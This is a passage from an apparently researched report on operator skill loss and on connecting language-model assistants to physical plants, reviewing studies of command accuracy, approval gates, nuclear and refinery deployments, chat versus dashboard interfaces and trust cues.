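The stall warning became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data that triggered it, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. To a pilot who had lost track of the situation, this correct action seemed to cause the alarm. Strauch adds that several simultaneous speed and stall alarms made the diagnosis harder.

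Both kinds of loss that Bainbridge describes appear in the report. The co-pilot's inputs were too large for an aircraft at high altitude, and the crew did not work out what was happening. However, the BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They may therefore have struggled because they had never learned the skill, rather than because it had faded.

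Losing the autopilot did not make the crash of Flight 447 inevitable. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and the crews kept control in all of them. Some crews did not recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but they mostly kept the aircraft close to its original height. These cases are better evidence of how a takeover usually goes than Flight 447, which shows how badly one can go.

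### What pilots forget

An accident rarely reveals whether an operator lost a skill or never had it. Strauch describes a captain who crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 after letting the speed drop too low. He had earlier failed two flight examinations, partly because he had trouble with instrument approaches. He usually let the autopilot fly those approaches, which may have hidden his weakness rather than caused it.

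Simulator tests give clearer evidence. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

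This partly contradicts Bainbridge's concern about manual skill, but a larger study supports her. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, who make far more landings. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

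The two findings can both be true, because a long-haul pilot may fly less precisely than a colleague with more recent practice and still fly safely. Neither study followed the same pilots for years, so differences in who flies which routes may explain part of the gap. In a slow process such as the steam system, the mental skills probably matter more.

Companies also influence how much practice people get. According to Strauch, the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed while landing in San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to use as much automation as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

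### Skill loss outside the control room

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

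The share fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place does not explain the drop.

The study was not a randomised trial, though. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that statistical adjustment did not capture.

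The examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. The software may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or a heavier workload or different patients may have lowered detection in both groups. Three months is a short time for experts to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have searched less carefully after getting used to software that pointed growths out, a habit that would perhaps be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it, on similar patients and with similar workloads.

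## Connecting a language model to a physical plant

The colonoscopy software only marks possible growths on a screen. A language-model assistant at the steam console could find a manual, explain an alarm or change the target pressure. The harm it can do by itself depends mainly on what engineers connect it to.

### Three grades of access

An assistant limited to document search can read manuals, procedures and old incident reports but has no connection to the plant. An assistant that gives live advice also receives current readings, and often forecasts from other software, but a person has to carry out its recommendations. An assistant with command access can change a setting or start a sequence through its output.

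| Grade | A request at the steam console | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | "Find the procedure for a stuck pressure gauge" | The answer comes from an outdated procedure |
| Live advice | "Why is the steam pressure falling?" | The answer explains a false reading as if it were true |
| Command access | "Take the steam target down by 1 bar" | The target goes up |

The grades limit only direct harm, because an operator who gets a wrong answer from a document search can still close the wrong valve by hand.

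*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a Stuttgart dissertation, connects a language model to machines through a digital twin, which is software that stays synchronised with the equipment. The twin describes the plant's current state to the model and provides functions the model can call. The model therefore doesn't have to handle the equipment's low-level connections, but its information about the plant is limited to what the twin contains. Xia says the design's limits include the need for precise digital descriptions and the continued need for people in safety-critical conditions.

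### Finding the right channel

Suppose the target pressure in the main steam pipe is 40 bar and the steam operator types, "Running a bit high, take the steam down by 1." The operator wants that target lowered by 1 bar, not 1 percent. The message leaves out both the pipe and the unit, so the assistant has to infer them or ask. If the operator speaks instead of typing, the transcript may already be wrong, since "fifteen" sounds much like "fifty" beside a running pump.

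Next, the software has to match the words to a channel, which is a single measurement or setting in the control system. Large sites have tens or hundreds of thousands of channels, often with names that only specialists can read. On a laser at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the channel that sets the terminal voltage is named TMVST.

In *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025), Hellert, Agladze and colleagues tried several ways of connecting a language model to a physical plant at working research facilities. Experts wrote the test questions.

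| Facility | How the model searches | Model | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara laser, about 300 channels | Reads the whole list at once | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | Over 90% |
| European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany | Picks a facility, device, location and property in turn | gpt-oss:120b | 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Advanced Light Source (ALS), an X-ray source in California | Browses a catalogue of about 10,000 key channels | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 104 | 93% |

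The ALS team first let a model query the raw channel database, which held 40 years of inconsistent names and few useful descriptions. The answers were often reasonable, but each question cost about a dollar and took 10 to 20 seconds. The team solved most of the problem by switching to a catalogue that already sorted the important channels by system and device.

Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and gpt-oss:120b from August 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so error rates are probably lower now, but even a stronger model can't work out what a channel means if nobody has described it.

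At 93 percent accuracy, an assistant gets about one question in 14 wrong. If a question needs three separate lookups and errors are independent, the assistant gets all three right about 80 percent of the time.

The remaining errors are harder to catch. These systems check that a channel exists, so they reject a name the model has made up but accept a real channel that is the wrong one. An adjustable quantity usually has at least two channels, one for the setpoint and one, called the readback, for the value the equipment reports. An assistant at the steam console that read the setpoint instead of the readback would answer "40 bar" to every question about the pressure, regardless of the actual pressure.

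### Procedures and live data

Most of a plant's documents are not in a language model's training data, so engineers usually add retrieval, in which software searches a document collection for passages that fit the request and adds them to the model's input. General models without retrieval tend to make up answers when pressed for details such as a reactor's safety margins, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). The university's assistant, RADIANT-LLM, gives the source and page number for its answers.

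A page number helps an operator check the answer, but the page itself may be out of date. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński et al., 2025) proposes that experts at a CERN particle detector give each document a period of validity, and retire or mark it when a newer procedure replaces it. The operator would see the version and date next to the answer. The experts would have to keep this up, and a plant that doesn't keep its paper procedures current probably won't keep the assistant's documents current either.

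Retrieval can also start from the wrong kind of document. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, has deployed software that supplies evidence about control logic to an operator assistant at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an early version that used an image-reading model to infer the connections in the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. This took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors, and only about half of the connections the model reported were real. The controls engineers then mentioned that their software could export the same information as structured data. Fu and Gabriel now use ordinary software to build and retrieve the evidence, and use the language model only to interpret questions and explain results.

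The stuck sensor can also mislead a language model that receives live readings. If the model receives only the latest value, 39 bar, it could recommend more fuel and argue for it clearly and well. It can weigh the flat trend, the open valve and the steam flow only if someone has arranged for it to receive them.

### From words to numbers

The assistant has to turn the steam operator's "down by 1" into a command. The software in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* gives the model three tools, which read a setting, overwrite it, or change it by an amount or a percentage. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, so the model only has to choose a tool and supply its inputs.

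The experiment used 50 typed commands on a Siemens industrial controller with four settings: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Some commands changed one setting and others changed all four. A command counted as correct only if every setting was right. The August 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini got 48, 48 and 49 commands right. Two open-weight models run on a local workstation, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32B, got 45 each. With only 50 commands, a gap of three or four could be due to chance.

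Most of the errors were lost minus signs. GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. GPT-5 nano treated "drop" as "set", so it set the speed to 5 instead of lowering it by 5. Qwen3 ran one command twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 mini's only failure was to ask for confirmation, which the scoring counted as an error, although an operator would often want it.

Excluding that case, the five models took 14 wrong actions in 250 commands, or about one in 18. Current models would probably drop fewer minus signs. But the test commands were short and tidy, and another language model wrote them. A plant would need to measure the error rate on commands its own operators type, including during night shifts.

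The same design then ran a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire, taking spoken requests and using a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a local processor. This demonstrated that the method works on real equipment but did not test its accuracy again.

### Checks, approval and execution

Suppose the steam controller accepts targets between 38.5 and 41.5 bar, and the operator's request should lower the target from 40 to 39. If the command runs twice, the second step would lower the target to 38, so the controller refuses it. If the minus sign is dropped, the new target is 41, and the controller accepts it because it is within range. A range check blocks values outside the limits, but it doesn't check whether a value within them matches the operator's request.

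Simulation can catch more because it tests what a command would do. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an experiment on trapped ions, charged particles that electric fields hold in place. A language-model agent writes the control programs, and faulty code could damage the apparatus. Each program first runs in a simulation of the hardware, which compares every operation with preset limits for each device. If the program passes, the system issues a token that lets it run, but for sensitive actions a person has to issue the token. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applies a similar idea to process plants, where agents plan a recovery from a fault and call validation tools before any action is taken.

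In a refinery, a simulation might show that a lower steam target would leave a compressor with too little steam. But the simulation starts from the plant's measured state, so with the stuck sensor it would start from 39 bar and show the extra fuel as acceptable.

The next step is the operator's approval, for which Mermer and colleagues propose a small set of "Quick Commands", each for one procedure that experts have approved in advance. The assistant would suggest a command, give its reasons and list the exact operations, and the operator would confirm in the ordinary control panel. For the steam target, the preview might read "40 → 41 bar", which gives an attentive operator a fair chance of spotting the error. Approving a final value instead of a change also helps, because "set to 39" does no harm if it runs twice.

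The plant can change while the request waits for an answer. Mermer and colleagues therefore want the software to check the detector's state again before it acts, and to block the command if there is, for example, a conflicting alarm.

A correct command may not take effect. The spray-coating machine replies in speech that it has increased the speed and started the process, but the software bases that reply on the result of its tools, which write numbers into the controller. The controller may have the new number even though the valve or motor has not moved. The display at Milford Haven had a related fault, showing a shut valve as open. An assistant would avoid most such errors if it reported success only after checking a separate measurement, though it would have to wait for a slow process to respond.

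### What nuclear plants have adopted

The most widely deployed system so far, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), has the lowest level of access. It became available to US nuclear plants in August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, built it with three industry bodies that had chosen the company through a competition: the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Electric Power Research Institute.

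NIVA started with two assistants. One answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning instead of keyword. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that plants tried them for six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. The search engine behind both assistants was trained on nuclear vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of documents from the US regulator.

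A third tool, for troubleshooting, would draft plans for dealing with degraded equipment. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for a regulator's meeting in March, scheduled it for the second quarter of the year. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in 2026. The delay is not surprising, because a plan for a failing pump has to fit the pump's actual condition, which document search alone can't supply.

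Atomic Canyon also sells a version that searches a single plant's procedures and maintenance history. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed it in November 2024. The plant's owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

By October 2026, most of the 94 US reactors had adopted some AI product, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article adds that neither NIVA nor any product from its competitor Nuclearn is used in plant operations. Much of their use is for paperwork, such as filing reports with the government. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn is also working with GSE Solutions to put AI into the simulators that train operators, where a wrong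 answer can't damage a reactor.

Automatic control is at an earlier stage. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy includes automating reactor control at national laboratories. Such automation need not involve a language model.

### A reactor testbed

Live advice for reactors has so far been a research subject. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a rig they built at Texas A&M University that imitates a small reactor without nuclear fuel. Electric heaters warm the fluid in the first of three connected loops, and a motorised rod stands in for a control rod.

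A small neural network, trained on data from the rig, forecasts temperatures, flows and power. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives these forecasts, the sensor readings and the operating limits as text, and answers the operator's questions. It had no tools in this study, so it could not control the rig directly. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is now well behind current models.

In the published example, the rig was idle at about 26 °C and the operator asked what would happen if it had to deliver 1.89 kW of electricity. GPT-4o copied the numbers correctly, gave the right temperature limits and recommended moving the rod gradually. It also listed the low power and low temperatures as signs of insufficient heating, although an idle rig is supposed to be cold. The model had compared the present readings with those forecast for after the power increase and treated the difference as a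 problem.

Lim and colleagues are more impressed than this example warrants. They credit the model with recommending steps of 5 percent and pauses of 30 seconds, but the response they print contains neither. They also report that it flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but they give no count. One worked scenario doesn't show how often the advice would be right, for this model or a newer one.

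The example shows how a forecasting error reaches the operator. The neural network predicted that the heaters would need 5.33 kW, when the true figure was 5.00 kW, and GPT-4o repeated 5.33 as the expected power. The network's forecast of electrical output was 42 percent too low. A language model that receives only the forecast is unlikely to detect such an error, and its fluent explanation may make the error more convincing.

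Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago have tried a similar division of labour. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, they combined an existing diagnostic program, PRO-AID, with generative AI that presents the diagnosis in a form operators can easily follow. If such a system identifies a leak correctly, that is mostly because of the diagnostic program.

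### The Port Arthur pilot

The same question of credit arises at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where operators have received live advice in a working control room. In October 2024, the company and its supplier Honeywell began a pilot on the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. The unit's turbines need a continuous supply of high-pressure steam. A dip in pressure can trip a compressor, shut down equipment and send gas to the flare.

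Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports the results of four uses:

| Use | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting dips in steam pressure | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before | Operators have acted on at least two alerts |
| Predicting levels in the coke drums | 75% accuracy | TotalEnergies dropped it |
| Predicting when heater tubes need cleaning | About 75% accuracy | Promising for scheduling |
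| Guidance on alarms | Covers more than 300 of the coker's tags, or signals | In extended evaluation |

All these figures come from the company and its supplier. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented them at Honeywell's user conference. He acknowledged the system's limits, saying that it needs support and is not "plug-and-play".

The earlier steam warnings don't appear to depend much on using a language model. The forecasts improved when engineers gave the model more numerical inputs, such as how fast the pressure was changing, how much it fluctuated and how far it was from the threshold. These are ordinary inputs for statistical prediction, and a program that can't process language could use them.

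The language model more likely contributes to the alarm guidance, which turns past alarms, operators' earlier responses and plant drawings into advice. AI models prepare the material offline, and TotalEnergies' experts checked and approved the guidance, so they could catch mistakes before operators saw them. However, pre-approved advice probably won't fit an unusual combination of faults, which is when an inexperienced operator needs help most.

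An extra ten minutes of warning would be valuable. In the steam example, it would double the time between the alarm and when the pipe reaches its limit. But two alerts in roughly a year is thin evidence, and it is hard to judge without knowing how many other alerts were false and how many dips came without an alert. Accuracy alone also says little about whether a use is worth keeping. TotalEnergies kept one of the two uses with 75 percent accuracy and dropped the other, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model.

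Honeywell released the product commercially in April 2026. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, warnings came an average of only 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. The difference from the Port Arthur figure may arise because this average covers two companies, or because the Port Arthur figure was measured from the earlier method's warning instead of from the alarm.

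### Accelerators and detectors

Physics laboratories have given language models more control than refineries and power stations have, probably because a mistake in a laboratory usually wastes experiment time, while separate systems protect people and equipment.

At the ALS, the Accelerator Assistant works on a control system with more than 230,000 channels. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes the assistant as the first system of its kind in a production synchrotron, a machine that makes X-rays from circling electrons. From one typed request, it can find the channels it needs, fetch past data, write and run a script, and analyse the results. The channel search cannot send commands, so a poor search can affect the accelerator only through the later steps that use its results.

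*Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for beamlines, the stations at a synchrotron where researchers use its X-rays. In one example, the agent set up and started a scan from a single request. The scan moved two motors, each within fixed bounds, and chose its own next measurement points. The agent's permissions depend on who has logged in, and the operator must approve or reject high-stakes actions in the chat. Separate protection refuses unsafe commands from the agent, a person or another program, and the designers do not count the agent as part of the safety system.

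Other laboratories are more cautious. The pilot that Mermer and colleagues propose at CERN would only read data at first and would add Quick Commands later. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a plan for the American particle physics laboratory, treats every output of a language model as a suggestion that a person must review and test.

The trapped-ion experiment has gone furthest. Its agent built a full set of calibration routines by itself and, with some guidance from an operator, stabilised the magnetic field using several instruments. The agent knew enough physics for the job, but people still had to step in when it was working on the wrong problem and did not recognise it. At the steam console, an agent with that weakness might keep refining its control of the fuel valve when the pressure gauge needed fixing.

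## Asking questions instead of reading displays

An operator who suspects that the pressure gauge is faulty can ask an assistant to check it against the steam flow. Without that suspicion, the operator would have no reason to ask but might still notice something odd on a display.

### Two channels

A display keeps showing and updating the steam trend while the operator is on the telephone. It also shows many values at once, so the operator can see that the pressure is rising although the fuel valve hasn't moved. Someone who only wanted the water level may notice this too, because its trend is next to the pressure trend.

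In a conversation, the operator gets one answer at a time, and each answer contains only what the assistant has selected. If a spoken assistant needed three seconds per value, 40 readings would take two minutes, and the first would be two minutes old by the end. A typed answer can show many values at once in a table or chart, but an ordinary chat message doesn't update, so "41 bar" stays in the chat window after the pressure has changed.

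Selecting information also makes an assistant useful. Displays show only what their designers put on them, and at Milford Haven no screen gave an overview of the process. An operator with an assistant could have asked whether more liquid was entering a vessel than leaving it. On a site with 100,000 channels, asking may also be much quicker than finding the right screen, but in both cases the operator has to think of the question first.

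### A slow drift

Suppose the fuel valve sticks slightly too far open, and the steam pressure rises from 40 bar by 0.05 bar a minute. It reaches the alarm threshold of 42 bar after 40 minutes. Ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so for the first few minutes the drift is hard to tell from noise.

After 20 minutes the pressure is about 41 bar. A trend display of the last hour now shows 40 minutes of small wobbles followed by a climb, next to a valve position that hasn't changed. The operator may still miss the climb, because it takes up a quarter of the graph's height on an axis from 38 to 42 bar but less than 2 percent on one from 0 to 60 bar.

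An operator who relies on the assistant might ask for the steam pressure at the same moment and hear that it is 41 bar and within limits, which is correct but omits that the pressure is rising. If the operator asked again ten minutes later, the answer would be 41.5 bar, and they would have to remember the first figure to notice the change. If the assistant can read past data, the operator could discover the drift at once by asking whether the pressure had been steady over the past hour, but people mostly think to ask that when they already suspect something.

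Software can also offer a warning unasked. Suppose it takes a reading every minute, fits a straight line to the last $n$ readings, and warns the operator if the line rises by more than 0.04 bar a minute. The typical error in the estimated slope is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. With 10 readings this comes to 0.022 bar a minute, almost half of the real drift. With 20 readings it falls to 0.008.

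| Readings in each check | False warnings in an eight-hour shift | Chance that the first full check catches the drift | Time left before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 20 | Almost none | 90% | 20 minutes |

Monitoring 100 such trends in a plant with the faster setting would produce about 170 false warnings per shift. The real number would probably be higher, because the calculation treats successive readings as independent, and real readings tend to stay high or low for several minutes. Warnings that operators didn't ask for therefore involve the same trade-off as alarms. Producing them doesn't require a language model, although one could explain the warning and answer questions about it.

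In this example, the ordinary alarm would be early enough because it leaves 100 minutes before the pipe reaches its 47 bar limit. The choice of interface matters more for the many quantities that have no alarm, and for faults that don't push any quantity past a limit.

### A chat assistant against a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of the two interfaces. In the study, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, most of them responsible for operations or production, used either a chat assistant or a dashboard of charts and filters. Both groups worked with the same invented factory data. The assistant used GPT-4o, the 2024 model also used in the Texas A&M reactor testbed, and could look up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records but not change anything.

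Each manager did three tasks online. The first was to find the day in May when the factory used the most energy. The second was to choose the cutting machines that would benefit most and second most from switching off automatically when idle. The third was to assign a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines, each from a different family. By the researchers' count, the tasks required 3, 4 and 16 separate pieces of information.

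| Measure | Interface | Easiest task | Middle task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | Assistant | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| | Dashboard | 34 | 34 | 51 |
| Accuracy | Assistant | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| | Dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time | Assistant | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| | Dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |

(The workload scores are approximate conversions from the five-point steps that Figliè and colleagues used in their analysis.)

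The assistant clearly lowered the workload that managers reported, by about 20 points on the easiest task and 11 on the hardest. The paper's discussion says the advantage disappeared on the hardest task, but its own estimate for that task is still reliably above zero.

The difference in accuracy is less clear. Averaged over the three tasks, the assistant was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the dashboard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 points less accurate to 6.4 points more. According to the paper's discussion, neither interface was reliably more accurate on any single task. This contradicts the paper's analysis, which puts the assistant 2 to 13 points ahead on the easiest task. There is better evidence that the assistant's accuracy relative to the dashboard fell between the easiest and hardest tasks, by about 11 points.

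The assistant was also reliably faster on the easiest task. The dashboard's lead on the other two could be due to chance.

Figliè and colleagues had predicted that the assistant's advantages would shrink as tasks got harder. They drew on Vessey's 1991 cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the task. A sentence suits a question with one answer, but assigning three crews means comparing several machines on several measures, which is easier when all the numbers stay in view. With a chat assistant, people have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

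### What the experiment leaves open

Practice could also explain part of this pattern. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the hardest last, so managers had time to get used to the dashboard before the hardest task. Their workload with the dashboard was about 34 on both of the first two tasks, even though the second was harder, as would be expected if practice helped. Figliè and colleagues kept the order fixed because each task built on the previous one, and they acknowledge that this partly confounds a task's difficulty with its place in the order.

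The accuracy figures are average scores with partial credit, not the share of managers who got the answer right. On the two harder tasks, they measure agreement with a formula the researchers chose. For the maintenance crew, for example, the formula weighted lost availability and downtime at 40 percent each and alarms at 15 percent. A manager who cared more about alarms could lose marks for a sensible choice.

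The results are hard to apply to a control room, mainly because every task began with a question. Of the 64 people with the assistant, 29 pasted in at least part of the task text. They finished about a minute faster per task than the others, with similar accuracy. The steam operator has no such text to paste. The data also stopped at a fixed moment, so nothing could drift while a manager was typing. The experiment tested how well each interface helps people answer a question they already have. It did not test whether they notice that something is wrong, and helping them notice is one of the main advantages of a display.

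Managers' jobs also involve planning and comparing, whereas console operators have to keep a process running. In the terms Fantini and colleagues use for factories, planning and comparing are tasks for the "manager in the mesh" rather than the "operator in the loop."

After each task, managers rated how likely they would be to act solely on information from their interface. The assistant and dashboard groups did not reliably differ, so lower workload did not come with greater willingness to rely on the assistant alone. Managers with the assistant were more willing than those with the dashboard to rely on their interface if they could first check the result with another analytical tool. This finding is weak because it was the only reliable difference among three questions, which were new and not yet validated, but it fits the idea of using the assistant to find an answer and a display to check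 it.

### When people have used both

A smaller, exploratory study by the same group, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence about preferences because all 20 participants used both interfaces. The participants, 18 of whom came from computer science, each did four tasks with data from a simulated factory, then said which interface they would choose in various circumstances.

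| What matters | Assistant | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| A direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| A complex task | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Confidence in the result | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The last row is surprising, especially since 12 of the 20 participants rated the assistant as more useful and only 2 rated the dashboard as more useful. In interviews, participants explained that the dashboard let them see the underlying values. Some had asked the assistant the same question again to see whether the answer changed, which used up some of the time it had saved them.

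This result seems to conflict with the managers' ratings, which showed no reliable difference in willingness to rely on either interface alone. But each manager used only one interface, so they had nothing to compare it with. The questions also differed, and computer science students may be more alert to a language model's mistakes than most managers.

One participant made the same distinction in an interview, saying that a dashboard helps when you don't yet know what to ask and a chatbot helps once you do. But others got lost in the dashboard, including one who zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back. A display that can reveal something unexpected is not much use to a person who can't find the right screen. An operator who uses the same console every day should have less trouble with this than a student in a one-hour session.

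How much people ask matters if they often don't know what to ask. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), 85 people acted as homeowners and used GPT-4o to find five changes in behaviour that would cut the energy bill. Although they had data on individual appliances and no time limit, the median prompt was only about 16 words long, and most participants left much of the analysis to the model.

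Jung and colleagues also compared groups with different levels of self-rated knowledge about building energy and about AI. Only 1 of 20 measures differed significantly, the number of appliances people identified, and it varied with knowledge of AI. They suggest that the model may let beginners do as well as experts. They may be right, but one significant result in 20 would also be expected by chance if none of the measures differed, and 85 people in four groups are too few to rule out moderate differences. The experiment had no group with a display, so it can't show whether people would have found better savings by looking at charts.

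MySmartE, an older home-energy platform, had both a voice and a visual interface. According to Jung and colleagues, users turned to the voice interface less often, and mainly for simple commands and queries. MySmartE predates language models, so people might talk to a current system more.

### Talking assistants in cars

No participant in these experiments was a licensed reactor operator, pilot or air traffic controller, and none supervised a process while it ran. Nuclear crews and airline pilots took part in simulator studies of earlier automation, but they did not use language models. These studies therefore give little basis for predicting how professionals would perform if they had to ask for information they now read from displays. Drivers are in a more similar position to these professionals, because the road keeps changing while they talk.

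Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, had 40 people take three drives of about 15 minutes each in a simulated car without automation. One drive had no assistant. On another, a voice made a scripted, sympathetic remark after each of four hazards, such as a child stepping into the road. On the third, the voice made the same remarks, and drivers could also talk to ChatGPT whenever they liked by saying "Hey, CARA".

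Drivers drove most steadily with ChatGPT. Lane deviation was about 16 percent lower than on either of the other drives, and acceleration and braking varied less. Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract drivers. They suggest that drivers may have chosen easy moments to talk, which would be an advantage of an assistant that responds only when asked.

However, a driver could stay in the middle of the lane and still notice the child late, and the study did not measure where drivers looked or how quickly they noticed hazards. Bond and colleagues cite earlier research in which verbal tasks interfered with the visual processing that driving requires. Only about a quarter of the 251 remarks and requests they classified concerned the drive itself, such as the speed limit or whether to overtake. The assistant ran in an app on a tablet behind the seat, apparently without data from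 the simulator, so it had no good basis for advice on overtaking.

An assistant can also start the conversation. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drowsiness under conditional automation, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over when asked. Forty people rode in a prototype on a closed test track, with a safety driver beside them. After half an hour of more varied driving, the car made seven dull laps of about three minutes each. On the sixth, an assistant using GPT-4 spoke to 25 participants for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. It did not speak to the other 15.

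Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. The two groups did not differ before the conversation. About a minute after it ended, those who had talked to the assistant rated themselves less sleepy than before and less sleepy than the other group. Video showed them looking around more and fidgeting less.

This fits Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when people have too little to do. But any interruption might have had the same effect, since the comparison group had only silence. Cockram and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues in which recorded messages every three minutes also reduced sleepiness. In a follow-up, drivers who heard recorded messages were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. So a language model may not be necessary, although people might tire of recorded messages sooner.

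The conversation also had drawbacks. One driver touched the steering wheel when the voice first spoke, then relaxed on realising it was not a takeover request. Several drivers who distrusted the car were already alert and found the assistant distracting. A participant in the comparison group, who tried the assistant only after the drive, worried that being asked to look around could take people's eyes off the road. The researchers did not use eye-tracking, so they could not check how often this happened.

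Feeling awake is also only part of being ready to take over. A steam operator roused by an assistant's small talk may still not know that the pressure has been rising for 20 minutes. The test-track assistant did direct drivers' attention to their surroundings, and a control-room version could send operators back to the display by asking them to describe the steam trend. The test-track drive ended with a takeover request. This could have shown whether the conversation improved more than the drivers' sleepiness ratings, but Cockram and colleagues left the takeover outside the scope of their paper.

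## Trust in an assistant that answers in sentences

When an operator asks an assistant for the steam pressure and is told that it is 41 bar and within limits, the operator has to decide whether to believe the answer. With a gauge, the operator has little to go on besides its reading and its record. With an answer in sentences, the operator can consider how well it reads, how sure it sounds, the reasons it gives, the documents it cites and how earlier answers turned out. People use all of these cues, including some that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

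Nearly all the evidence comes from outside control rooms. Most participants were online volunteers, students or physicians, and none was running a physical process.

### When a cue is worth something

A cue is useful only if it accompanies a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant is right 93 percent of the time and sounds confident in 95 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones. By the same calculation as for the sensor alarm, a confident answer is right about 94 percent of the time, so the operator learns almost nothing from the confident tone. A hesitant answer is right 82 percent of the time, which is a little more informative. If the assistant sounded confident in only 40 percent of its wrong answers, a hesitant answer would be right only about half the time, so the operator would have good reason to check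 it.

### Fluency and length

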